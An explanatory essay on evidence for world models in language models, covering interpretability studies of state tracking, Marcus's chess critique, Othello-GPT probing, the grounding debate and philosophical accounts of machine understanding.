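The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. Information about the answer came directly from the word "sock" in the original list. If the models had rewritten the state, it should have passed through their updated representation of Box R. Oh and Demberg also found that one group of components passes on the answer's position rather than the object itself. They copied the group's attention pattern from a prompt in which the answer was at position 0 to one in which it was at position 1, and the model's score for "rabbit", the object at position 0, rose by 6.79. As a control, they copied the pattern from a prompt with different objects but the answer in the same position, and the score for that prompt's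 answer rose by only 0.26.

In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads, the components that move information between words, were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time. The whole model was always right, and random sets of 38 heads were right 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three objects.

A person could follow a shell game in much the same way, by remembering where the cups started and how they moved, then working out where the ball is only when someone asks. They could answer correctly without ever picturing where all the cups are now. Oh and Demberg's models represent what changed and use it, so their success doesn't come from word associations. But if a world model must include a readable record of the current state, these models have that record only for the box in question, and only when it is needed.

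Transformers can keep track of changes more systematically when their training requires it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models learned one of two methods. Some combined neighbouring swaps into larger rearrangements, then combined those, and so on. Others first used an easy clue, whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, to rule out some possible orders. Tang and colleagues suspect that models did not work this way in the box task because the texts name the objects, which lets a model look up the answer instead of computing the state step by step.

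There is less evidence on spatial layout. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) report in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* that linear probes can read the positions of objects from a model's activations, and that interventions support the view that the model uses this information. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, notes that research on the internal workings of language models has rarely looked at spatial cognition.

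### Illegal chess moves

Gary Marcus thinks large language models have no proper world models, and his main evidence is chess. In his 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things. A world model of chess should be easy to form, because the rules are fixed and a large language model has probably read them many times, along with a vast number of games. Yet according to Marcus, language models play decently in familiar openings, where they can copy recorded games, but often get lost by the middle of the game and start making illegal moves.

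In one of Marcus's examples, ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen can't jump over a knight and explained why, but it tried to make that move in a game a reader sent him. Marcus concludes that ChatGPT can repeat the rules of chess but has not connected them to a board.

Marcus also asked the computer scientist Mathieu Acher to test newer systems. Acher played against two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, and reported that neither could keep to legal moves. o3 made an illegal move after as few as four moves. Both are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, but this did not prevent the errors. Marcus doesn't say whether the two models had tools, such as a program that checks moves, or which version of ChatGPT moved the queen.

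Marcus calls Othello the "only solid result" he has seen for a generative system that reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has found such a model in a more complicated game. That second claim was already out of date, since a 2024 study by Karvonen, cited by Barenholtz, had read a chess board from a network trained on chess moves. But that network was also trained only on games, so the study doesn't answer Marcus's point about chatbots.

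The illegal moves show that these systems could not be relied on to choose moves from a correct board. This is a failure by Marcus's standard, since his definition requires stability. Concluding that the models had no internal board requires more evidence. In one of Acher's games, o3, playing White, tried to capture a knight on d7 with a pawn. The capture was illegal only because Black's queen was pinning the pawn, so moving it would have exposed White's king to check. The model could have represented every piece on the right square and still failed to account for the pin.

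In a footnote, Marcus mentions a paper in which Feng, Russell and Steinhardt argue that language models can represent simple facts faithfully in their activations but still fail to express them faithfully. If that happens in chess, a model could represent the board correctly but still play an illegal move. Marcus suspects that the representations themselves also fail in more complicated cases, but he offers this only as an intuition.

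The Othello network trained on championship games has a partial record of the board, which suggests a position between these two. A large language model that learned chess from human games might well be similar.

### Unfamiliar games

Marcus's chess examples are from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how often a current model would make an illegal move. He also claims, much more broadly, that large language models "never induce proper worlds of anything" and do everything through mimicry. The swap task counts against the mimicry claim, because the models had to combine a list with a change to it, and Oh and Demberg traced how they did so.

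Unfamiliar games would be a harder test of the claim. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of such games in which the player isn't told the rules and has to work out from experience what each action does and how to win. A model could not do well on them just by repeating games it had read about.

But even a high score would not show what kind of record the model keeps. The model might represent each game's state and rules in its activations, or it might develop rules of thumb by trial and error that are good enough to win. It might also keep track of the game in text that it writes as it plays, in which case much of the record would be outside its activations.

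A chatbot that played perfectly legal chess would raise the same problem. If it wrote out the position after every move, it would have a written record of the board, so its legal play would reveal little about whether it could track the board internally. If it called a chess program to check its moves, its legal play would reveal even less.

A better test of Marcus's claim would use a current model without tools or written reasoning, in positions far from any recorded game. When the model made an illegal move, researchers could probe its activations for a representation of the board. If the move was legal on the represented board, the model had probably lost track of the pieces. If the represented board matched the real one, editing it would show whether the model had used it and misapplied the rules, or had chosen the move without using it.

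## Whether the internal board is about Othello

Probes and edits can show that a network contains and uses a record with the structure of a game board, but not what makes it a record *of* that game. Yetman's criteria for representation don't settle this either, because they allow the represented feature to be anything, including a feature of the network's own input. The question matters for Othello-GPT because people use the result to answer Bender and Koller's argument that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

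One can argue from Othello-GPT that a system can get from form to what the form is about. On this argument, the lists of moves are form, and the board is what they describe. Nobody gave the network a board, yet it recovered the board from the moves.

The doubtful step is the claim that in recovering the board, the network recovered what the moves are *about*.

### Fruit and lamps

Every square could be renamed after a fruit, so that E3 becomes "mango" and D3 becomes "fig". After "mango, fig", the next token is equally likely to be any of the five fruits that stand for C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. The training data are the same as before, because the network only receives index numbers, and "mango" can take the number that E3 had. Training from the same starting weights would therefore produce the same network.

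Suppose a town has 64 lamps, 60 of which have switches named after fruit. Two people take turns pressing switches. Each press lights a lamp in that person's colour, and the wiring makes other lamps change colour exactly as discs do in Othello. A log of the presses would look just like the fruit version of an Othello game. A network trained on such logs would develop the same internal structure as Othello-GPT, although its data came from lamps.

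The experiments on Othello-GPT can't distinguish these cases. Researchers train a probe to detect "D4 is mine" using labels they get by replaying the moves under the rules of Othello. Someone who replayed the same list on the lamps could label the same activations "the fourth lamp on Mill Street is mine" and get the same accuracy. The edits would work equally well under either description.

Even if the record is about Othello, the structure doesn't determine which square is which. Reflecting the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps E3 with C5, for example, but leaves the pattern of the four starting discs unchanged. It also turns every legal game into another legal game that random play produces equally often. Someone who recorded games using the reflected names throughout would therefore produce data with exactly the same statistics.

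The relabelling argument shows only that nothing inside the network determines what the internal board is about. The board could still be about something, just as a printed map of Toronto is a map of Toronto even though it would also fit a perfect replica of the city. Anyone who thinks the board is about Othello must either hold that shared structure is enough or appeal to something outside the network.

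### Shared structure

On a structural account, a system represents something at least partly because relations among its internal states match relations among the things represented. Let *v*(*s*) be the network's record after a list of moves *s*, and let *f* translate records into boards. If *U* is the change that a move *m* makes to the board, then, apart from the network's errors,

*f*(*v*(*s* followed by *m*)) = *U*(*f*(*v*(*s*)))

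The equation also holds for the lamps if we add a second translation, from boards to lamps, so structure alone gives no reason to think the internal board is about discs rather than lamps.

A defender can accept this and say that the record is about what the two systems have in common. That is quite plausible for a game, since people play Othello on screens without any discs, and two people pressing switches under the same rules would arguably be playing it too. If "Othello" means the abstract game, structure may be enough to make the record about Othello, but it wouldn't make the record about any particular set of discs or any game that somebody played.

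This answer is less attractive for cities and people, because a thought about Paris is not equally about another city with the same layout. Anders Søgaard has nevertheless used structural correspondences to argue that language models represent the world and to answer Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. His later Othello study with Yuan doesn't address this problem, because a network trained on the lamp logs would have matched their networks as well as those networks matched each other.

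In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that structural correspondences are too common to create meaning by themselves. He traces this worry back at least to the mathematician Max Newman in 1928. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but the frog's brain would not represent the asteroids. Williams therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the internal structure, and that the system's success at its task depend on how well that structure matches the thing represented.

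Othello-GPT meets the sensitivity requirement, since editing the record changes its predictions. The success requirement is harder to apply because the record matches several things equally well, including one that is purely formal. The list of moves completely determines whether D4 is white, so "D4 is white" can be redescribed as a complicated property of that list, which someone could calculate by manipulating symbols without thinking of discs.

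Williams raises the same question about language models, whose activations might match the world only as a side effect of matching the statistics of text. He proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit the world more closely than the statistics, or the reverse, and seeing which change helps more. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, although Canberra is the capital. The synthetic Othello games contain no such cases, because every list is legal and the board always agrees with the list. That makes them ideal for showing that a network can learn a hidden state, but it also means they can't show whether the network represents that state or the corresponding property of the list.

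### History and function

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, never to the things the words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same problem in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) for neural networks, which work with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

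They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, solves the problem. Linking a word to a mental image, for example, leaves open what connects the image to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

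The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about the thing it refers to through a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Certain neurons in the visual system meet both conditions for edges. They tend to fire when an edge is in view, and evolution preserved them because they did. Because they have this function, a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

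Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this to Othello-GPT. Training shaped directions in the model's activations that encode the board, because these directions helped it predict legal moves in many different games. They conclude that the directions acquired the function of carrying information about the state of the game, so what they encode is correct or incorrect depending on the actual position. Their more general claim is that training on prediction alone may be enough for reference, which they present more tentatively in a blog post about the paper than their argument about chatbots.

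This gives a clear answer to the relabelling argument. Two identical networks can represent different things if one learned from Othello games and the other from lamps. Photographs work the same way. If photographs of two identical twins look exactly alike, each is still a picture of the twin who stood in front of the camera.

The claim that Othello-GPT learned from "form alone" is also ambiguous. The network received only form, but that form came from games of Othello. If a connection to those games can help create meaning, training only on form doesn't cut a system off from the world in the way the octopus story suggests.

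It is less clear whether training selected for the right thing. Training compared the network's predictions with the next token and never compared the network's internal record with a board. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can have an immediate function, here predicting tokens, and a further function that it serves by doing so. In an example that Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a frog snaps at small dark flying things, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, so the frog has made a mistake if it catches something else. The reply works reasonably well for Othello-GPT. A program that picks random legal moves has to keep track of the position, so a position, rather than a set of lamps, helped to determine each next token.

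But it was a position in a computer's memory, and nobody placed any discs or played to win. On the historical account, the synthetic network's record is therefore about simulated games. The championship network's record is more plausibly about games that people played, although it is much less accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they hold that reference depends on what a state has the function of tracking, even if it often fails to track it.

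Two readers who commented on the blog post think the account attributes meaning too readily. Wolfgang Stegemann objects that all the meaning comes from people, who write the training data, set the goals and interpret the output. Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the settings of ordinary industrial controllers because those settings guide successful behaviour. On this account, a controller's internal states might well be about an oven's temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, since they say that having such content doesn't require a mind or an understanding of language.

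*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. For Othello-GPT, grounding would at least determine what counts as a mistake in the model's internal record of the board. If that record showed D4 as black when it is white, it would be wrong about the game, not just unhelpful for predicting the next token.

### Contact with the world and intent

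Others think that neither structure nor training history is enough to make the internal board about Othello. Meaning in Bender and Koller's main sense requires communicative intent, and the random moves Othello-GPT was trained on had none. Since there was no intent to recover, Othello-GPT is neither a counterexample to their claim about meaning in this sense nor evidence for it.

The championship games differ slightly because whoever writes down a move to E3 means to report it, even though the player was trying to win, not to communicate. That intent is the same for every token, so there is almost nothing to learn about it.

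Another possible requirement is contact with the things represented, which a network may still lack when it is trained on pictures as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière test this by imagining an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link the word "coconut" to the look and feel of coconuts. But it would still have only recordings of other people's lives, just as a language model has only text that other people have written. Training Othello-GPT on films of games would likewise give it much richer data but no contact with a board.

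Direct contact with a thing can't always be necessary for thinking about it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the word from others. A defender of the contact requirement can reply that these people have touched, seen and used many other things, and understand talk of uranium partly through them. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their post that a language model's complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. Othello-GPT has no contact with anything, so if some contact is necessary, its record of the board isn't about Othello, and the same conclusion applies to a model trained only on text.

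### Text that people wrote about things

The relabelling argument applies to English too. If every word were given a nonsense name but kept its index number, training would produce the same model. But while it is easy to invent lamps that follow the rules of Othello, it is much harder to invent a different set of places, people and events that matches everything in a library. The structural account is therefore more promising for a language model than for Othello-GPT, provided the language model has captured enough of the structure.

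The evidence that language models use such structure is patchier than the evidence for Othello-GPT. Williams discusses a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found an operation inside a model that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Applied to other countries, the same operation often produced or favoured their capitals, but in 37% of cases it had no effect. In another study, Chen and colleagues read the coordinates of cities from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations away from the correct values. The models became much worse at naming the country each city was in. Williams objects that the researchers didn't compare this with the effect of disturbing word statistics, so the results don't show whether the models were using the coordinates or the statistics.

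On the historical account, language models have an advantage over Othello-GPT because of the text they are trained on. People wrote about Paris because they had been there or had heard about it from others who had, while nothing comparable connects the synthetic games to discs on a table. However, text is connected to the world more loosely than game records are to Othello. Each move in a record corresponds to a move in the game, but people write about coconuts when there are none nearby, and about places that don't exist.

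Selection is a bigger difficulty for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard games as a special case, with fixed pieces, explicit rules and a definite standard of success. They expect training on text prediction to give internal states the function of tracking the world only in limited domains. For chatbots, they rely mainly on further training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind people prefer. They argue that if people prefer true answers, this training selects internal states for carrying information about the facts.

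Williams makes a similar distinction by imagining that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The answer is a success if the model's task is only to continue text as people would, but a mistake if further training has given it the task of telling the truth. Othello-GPT had no such training, so its result can't support the part of the case for language models that depends on it.

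The argument isn't conclusive, because the people who judge the answers may not have heard about Kraków either. They would then reward "Warsaw", and training would favour what they believe over what is true. A defender can reply that judges are right often enough for truth to explain most of what they reward. This reply is more convincing for capital cities than for questions that judges often get wrong.

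Almost every sentence a language model learns from was written with a communicative intent, which the random games lacked, so a language model has something to recover that Othello-GPT never had. This doesn't answer Bender and Koller, because their argument was about ordinary text from the start. Refuting them on their own terms would require evidence that a model had recovered what writers meant, and Othello-GPT's record of the board is not evidence of that.

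## World models and understanding

Philosophers who accept that Othello-GPT has a world model still disagree about what this shows about understanding. Freeborn concludes that the network understands Othello in a limited sense that he defines. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a world model is not enough for human-level understanding, but they allow that AI systems might understand in some other way. Both conclusions could be true because they concern different senses of "understanding".

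### A thin account

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn starts from the idea that understanding something means being able to predict it from an internal model, without relying on luck or rote memory. On his account, a system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising cases.
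- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive roughly correct claims about the property.

For Othello-GPT, the model is the record of the board, the bridge principles include the convention that each token names a square, and the claims are predictions of legal moves. Freeborn concludes that the network has "a systematic understanding of the Othello game" and of the current board.

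Freeborn's account of understanding is deliberately minimal and doesn't require consciousness, language or the ability to explain. A physicist can catch a ball without solving any equations, and a chess grandmaster relies on patterns they can't fully describe. Freeborn counts both as tacit understanding. He also treats understanding as a matter of degree. For example, Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be by interpolating between his observations, Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity.

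To separate understanding from memorisation, Freeborn uses a measure of compression. Let *D* be the data, *H* a hypothesis about them and *L* the length of the shortest description. The hypothesis captures a real pattern only if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

The rules of Othello make it possible to encode the data in far fewer bits, whereas a look-up table saves none because it is as long as the data. For example, after the moves E3 and D3, specifying one of the 58 empty squares takes about 5.9 bits, but specifying one of Black's five legal moves takes only 2.3.

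A second test is whether the system's predictions survive changes that make no difference to the property. If *p̂*(*S*, *ω*) is what system *S* predicts in situation *ω*, and π is a change of this kind, then

*p̂*(*S*, *ω*) ≈ *p̂*(*S*, π(*ω*))

One such change is reaching the same Othello position by a different order of moves. When Vafa and colleagues tested this, the network trained on synthetic games almost always passed, but the one trained on championship games failed. On this account, the championship network would have a much shallower understanding of which moves are legal.

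Freeborn's verdict goes slightly further than his conditions allow. He requires the system itself to derive claims about the property, and he says that probes researchers add afterwards are not part of the system. Othello-GPT predicts the next move but never who owns a square such as D4. His conditions therefore support saying that it uses a model of the board to understand which moves are legal, but they don't clearly support saying that it understands the board too. The difference would matter more in a chatbot, which might contain an accurate record that never affects its answers.

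### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn thinks deep learning systems often have real but fragmented understanding, a view he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. This understanding falls short of a scientific ideal in which a few explicit principles cover many cases. Networks tend instead to learn a patchwork of local rules, in terms that don't match the natural variables of the subject. They may also rely on cues that happen to work only in the training data.

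Freeborn's explanation is that training rewards low error, so once a patchwork predicts well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with something more unified. One of his exceptions is a small network that learned addition modulo 113, in which totals wrap around as hours do on a clock, so that 110 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised its training examples, and only much later found a general method that worked on new pairs. He attributes the change partly to a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and partly to there being a simple rule to find.

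He describes Othello-GPT as a mild case of mismatched variables, because it records discs as "mine" and "theirs" where researchers first looked for black and white. This is an odd example, since whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so the network's variables suit the game better than the researchers' labels did. The A4 rule is a better example, because it is sometimes wrong and doesn't apply to equivalent lines on the board. If many such rules produce the network's record of the board, that record can be nearly complete even though the network's grasp of how discs turn over is fragmented.

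Freeborn does not extend his conclusion to large language models. He says that one would first have to ask whether a model understands language, and then whether that gives it an understanding of the world. His conclusion about Othello-GPT does not answer either question.

### Three levels

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* divides understanding into levels. Its authors, Beckmann and Queloz, take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they look for three kinds inside networks:

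- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing, such as descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a store of facts with a rule that generates them.

Beckmann and Queloz place Othello-GPT at the middle level of understanding. They call its understanding dynamic because its record of the board changes with every move, whereas a model's record of Marie Curie's profession is fixed in training. Their example of principled understanding is a network that learned modular addition. It represents each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining the rotations, so totals of 113 or more wrap around.

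Beckmann and Queloz also consider a sceptical comparison with a climate model. Jet streams emerge in the model's calculations, and a trained classifier could detect them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT, that editing that state changes the moves the network predicts, and that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, roughly in a grid. The grid is the weakest of these points, because Li and colleagues found a fainter version of it even when they trained probes on random projections of the moves, and Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses it.

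The edits don't fully answer the sceptic either. Altering the winds in a climate model to move a jet stream would change its forecast too. The three replies are good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, but the sceptic's point was that a system can contain something, and even depend on it, without understanding it. To infer understanding from this representation, Beckmann and Queloz need their starting assumption that understanding consists in grasping connections, and a sceptic may require more than that.

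They see further evidence in the network trained on championship games, whose choice of move depended on squares all over the board. They take this as a sign that the network treats the board as a system of related facts. But its internal record of the board was much less accurate, so some of this dependence could reflect mistakes in that record. They are more cautious about other systems, calling Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment and warning that tracking 64 squares does not guarantee an ability to track the wider world.

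### Why a domino never falls

Gupta and Pruthi take a world model to be an internal representation of objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. To show what this can leave out, they use cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment about a computer made of dominoes.

Each domino stands up again shortly after it falls, so signals can run along the rows repeatedly, split, join and go around in loops. The builder has arranged the rows to test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes end to end in an input row and tips over the first. The falling dominoes set off tests for whether 2, 3, 5 and other possible factors divide the number. If one does, a signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch; otherwise, a signal runs down the prime stretch.

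Suppose an observer asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A much better answer than any description of the individual dominoes is that 641 is prime. A model that tracks every domino can be used to show that the domino's neighbour never fell, and neither did the neighbour's neighbour. Tracing this back to the start gives a correct answer, but only that the motion begun by the first domino never reaches this one.

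The better answer covers every domino in the divisor stretch at once and also extends to other inputs. The domino stays standing for 643, which is prime, and falls for 642, which is even. A model that tracked only dominoes could predict both results by simulating the whole cascade again, but nothing in it would connect 641 with 643.

One reply is that a world model could represent "641 is prime" as a state. Gupta and Pruthi accept that this would meet their objection, but they think no finding could then count against the view that understanding consists in having a world model. If mathematical properties, historical background and people's motives can all be states, a defender can explain away any failure of understanding by adding another state. They also think the reply is circular, because the states that were supposed to explain understanding would already contain it.

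The objection is good against a definition of understanding but weaker against a claim about a particular network. Researchers could train a network to predict the dominoes, probe it for whether the input is prime, and edit its record of this to see whether the predictions for the divisor stretch change. The network might fail this test. Researchers looked for black and white in Othello-GPT with linear probes and didn't find them, so they could not attribute any state they liked to the network.

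The colour of the disc on D4 plays a role in Othello rather like that of primality in the domino computer. No token mentions it, yet it explains why C4 can follow E3 and D3. Othello-GPT represents that colour and uses it, so a system that tracks states can sometimes represent the fact that explains a sequence. But the domino case does show that a world model can be accurate and still represent the wrong things. Anyone who says that a network understands because it has a world model still has to explain why the states it represents are the ones that matter.

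### Proofs and theories

Gupta and Pruthi's other cases are about reasons. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check a proof want to know why the steps come in that order, as well as whether each step is valid.

A famous one-sentence proof by Don Zagier illustrates the difference. It shows that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For 13, it considers the positive whole numbers that satisfy

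*x*² + 4*yz* = 13

There are three solutions (*x*, *y*, *z*): (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Swapping *y* and *z* exchanges the first two but leaves (3, 1, 1) unchanged, and that solution gives 13 = 3² + 2². If the number of solutions is always odd, the swap must always leave at least one unchanged. Zagier proves that the number is odd by pairing the solutions in another, far less obvious way.

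A reader can check a proof line by line without seeing why anyone would think of its key step. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a model of the proof as a series of logical states is enough to check it, but not to identify the key step, explain why it was a natural one to try, or summarise the strategy.

The last case comes from Karl Popper. In 1913, the physicist Niels Bohr proposed that electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits and that they emit light when they jump to a lower one. Someone could picture all this accurately and still find it arbitrary. The theory makes sense once they know the problem it solved, which was that heated elements emit light at sharply separated frequencies, although classical physics predicted a continuous range.

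These are demanding examples, and Gupta and Pruthi decide in advance what the world model in each one contains rather than testing a network. The examples still show that we can't, in general, infer human-level understanding from a world model. They have less force against Freeborn's claim about Othello-GPT, because the moves in the synthetic games were random and so there were no reasons behind them to grasp. A proof does have such reasons, even if its steps can seem, as Poincaré wrote, "engendered by caprice" to someone who only checks them.

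### The Chinese Room

Searle's Chinese Room, which Andrew Ng discussed alongside Othello-GPT, is a more basic objection because it is meant to apply to every program, whatever the program represents. Ng answered it with the systems reply, which holds that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person following the rulebook doesn't. In Freeborn's terms, the reply changes which system counts as the agent. Searle's response to the systems reply was that a person who memorised the rulebook would become the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

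Othello-GPT shows that learning from symbols alone can produce a procedure that keeps a record of something the symbols don't state, in this case the board position. The rulebook in Searle's Chinese room could contain such a procedure rather than a huge table of questions and answers, which seems a poor candidate for understanding. Defenders of the systems reply can therefore point to a specific part of the system that changes as the game goes on and affects the answer.

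Othello-GPT makes the systems reply less vague, but it does not refute Searle. In an Othello version of his Chinese room, a person receives lists of moves in an unfamiliar script. With one rulebook, the person puts two-coloured counters on a grid, turns over enclosed rows, and replies with the symbol for any square where a new counter would enclose others. The person would probably soon understand how the game works, except how the winner is decided. Another rulebook lists Othello-GPT's 25 million weights and explains how to multiply them. The person would again give legal replies, but would never notice a board.

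Both procedures keep track of the discs, but whether the person understands depends on how the rules are written. A defender of the systems reply can take this to show that it is a mistake to look for understanding in the person. Searle's supporters can say that neither the person nor the whole system understands anything in the room with the weights. No probe or edit will settle the dispute, because both sides can accept that the record of the discs exists and affects the replies.

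### Winning, explaining and a larger board

A human player can do more than find legal moves. They know what winning is, can explain a move and can adapt to a ten-by-ten board. The accounts differ over how much this matters:

| Ability | Freeborn | Middle level in Beckmann and Queloz | Cases in Gupta and Pruthi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know what winning is | Only for understanding winning | Not required | Suggest that it matters |
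| Explain a move | Not required | Not required | Suggest that it matters |
| Adapt to a 10×10 board | Raises the degree | Not required | Do not address it |

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to predict moves, and tested whether its moves were legal and whether they depended on the board. Neither the training nor the tests required it to represent winning as a goal. A similar network that Vafa and colleagues trained further could usually identify which colour had more discs. A network can therefore easily learn to identify who is ahead, but it could do so without any tendency to choose moves that lead to a win. On Freeborn's account, a network can understand legal moves without representing winning as a goal, but "the Othello game" is then too broad a description of what it understands.

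Othello-GPT can output only the names of squares, so its inability to explain a move in words isn't evidence for or against its understanding Othello. Researchers can explain a move by pointing to the discs in the network's record of the board that made the move legal, but the network doesn't produce that explanation itself.

A human player can adapt to a larger board because the rule they know doesn't depend on the board's size. Othello-GPT can't be given the same test without modification, because it has no tokens for the extra squares. Freeborn would count success as a sign of deeper understanding but wouldn't treat failure as proof that there was none. He points out that a physicist who catches a ball on Earth would probably drop one on the Moon. Beckmann and Queloz would look for principled understanding, and they distinguish a rule that a network learned in training from the ability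 to work out a new rule on the spot. A player who hears about the larger board and immediately plays correctly has something closer to that ability.

### Many mechanisms at once

A list of abilities is more informative about people than about networks, because in people the listed abilities usually go together. Someone who can explain a chess move can normally also tell whether it is legal. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this expectation is wrong for large language models. They call it "monophonic" because it assumes that all of a system's abilities come from a single source of understanding.

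In one analogy, a language model is like a jury with a new panel every day. Each panel reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own, and on the last day the jury must give one verdict. Some notes contain careful reasoning, others are crude guesses, and no juror sees the whole case. The panels stand for the model's layers, which contain many mechanisms that add to, duplicate or outweigh one another.

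When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the answer is near 92 and another computes that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95, although neither can do the sum alone. In another study that Queloz and Beckmann discuss, Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest. They found several such sets, with little overlap, so the understanding may not be located in any single part of the model.

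Queloz and Beckmann don't rule out understanding in language models, but they tie it to "sound circuitry", meaning internal organisation that matches the relevant structure of a subject closely enough to give reliable answers. This circuitry must also be active when it is needed and control the model's output. They disagree with Freeborn's description of such understanding as fractured, because the word suggests that it was once unified, whereas overlapping mechanisms can make a system more robust.

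Queloz and Beckmann also argue that people need some concept like understanding. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. She can't decide from a high average score on past cases, since she doesn't know which of those cases are relevantly similar. She needs to know whether the model tracked the causes of the illness or only the wording of the notes. They think any question precise enough to help her relies on the idea of understanding, whatever she calls it.

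Othello-GPT fits well with the view that several mechanisms in a network can compete to determine its output. Some of its components correct the mistakes of others, and turning off the neurons that detect a legal pattern barely lowers the probability of the corresponding move. On this view, it is more useful to ask when the record of the board controls the network's moves than whether the network understands Othello. A legal move near the end of a game, for example, might come from a shortcut, while an illegal move could come from a network whose correct record of the board was overridden by some other mechanism.

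This approach makes claims about understanding easier to test, but also much less informative than people expect. We would expect a friend who understands Othello to be able to explain a move and cope with a larger board, but we have no reason to expect either from Othello-GPT just because it is said to understand which moves are legal.
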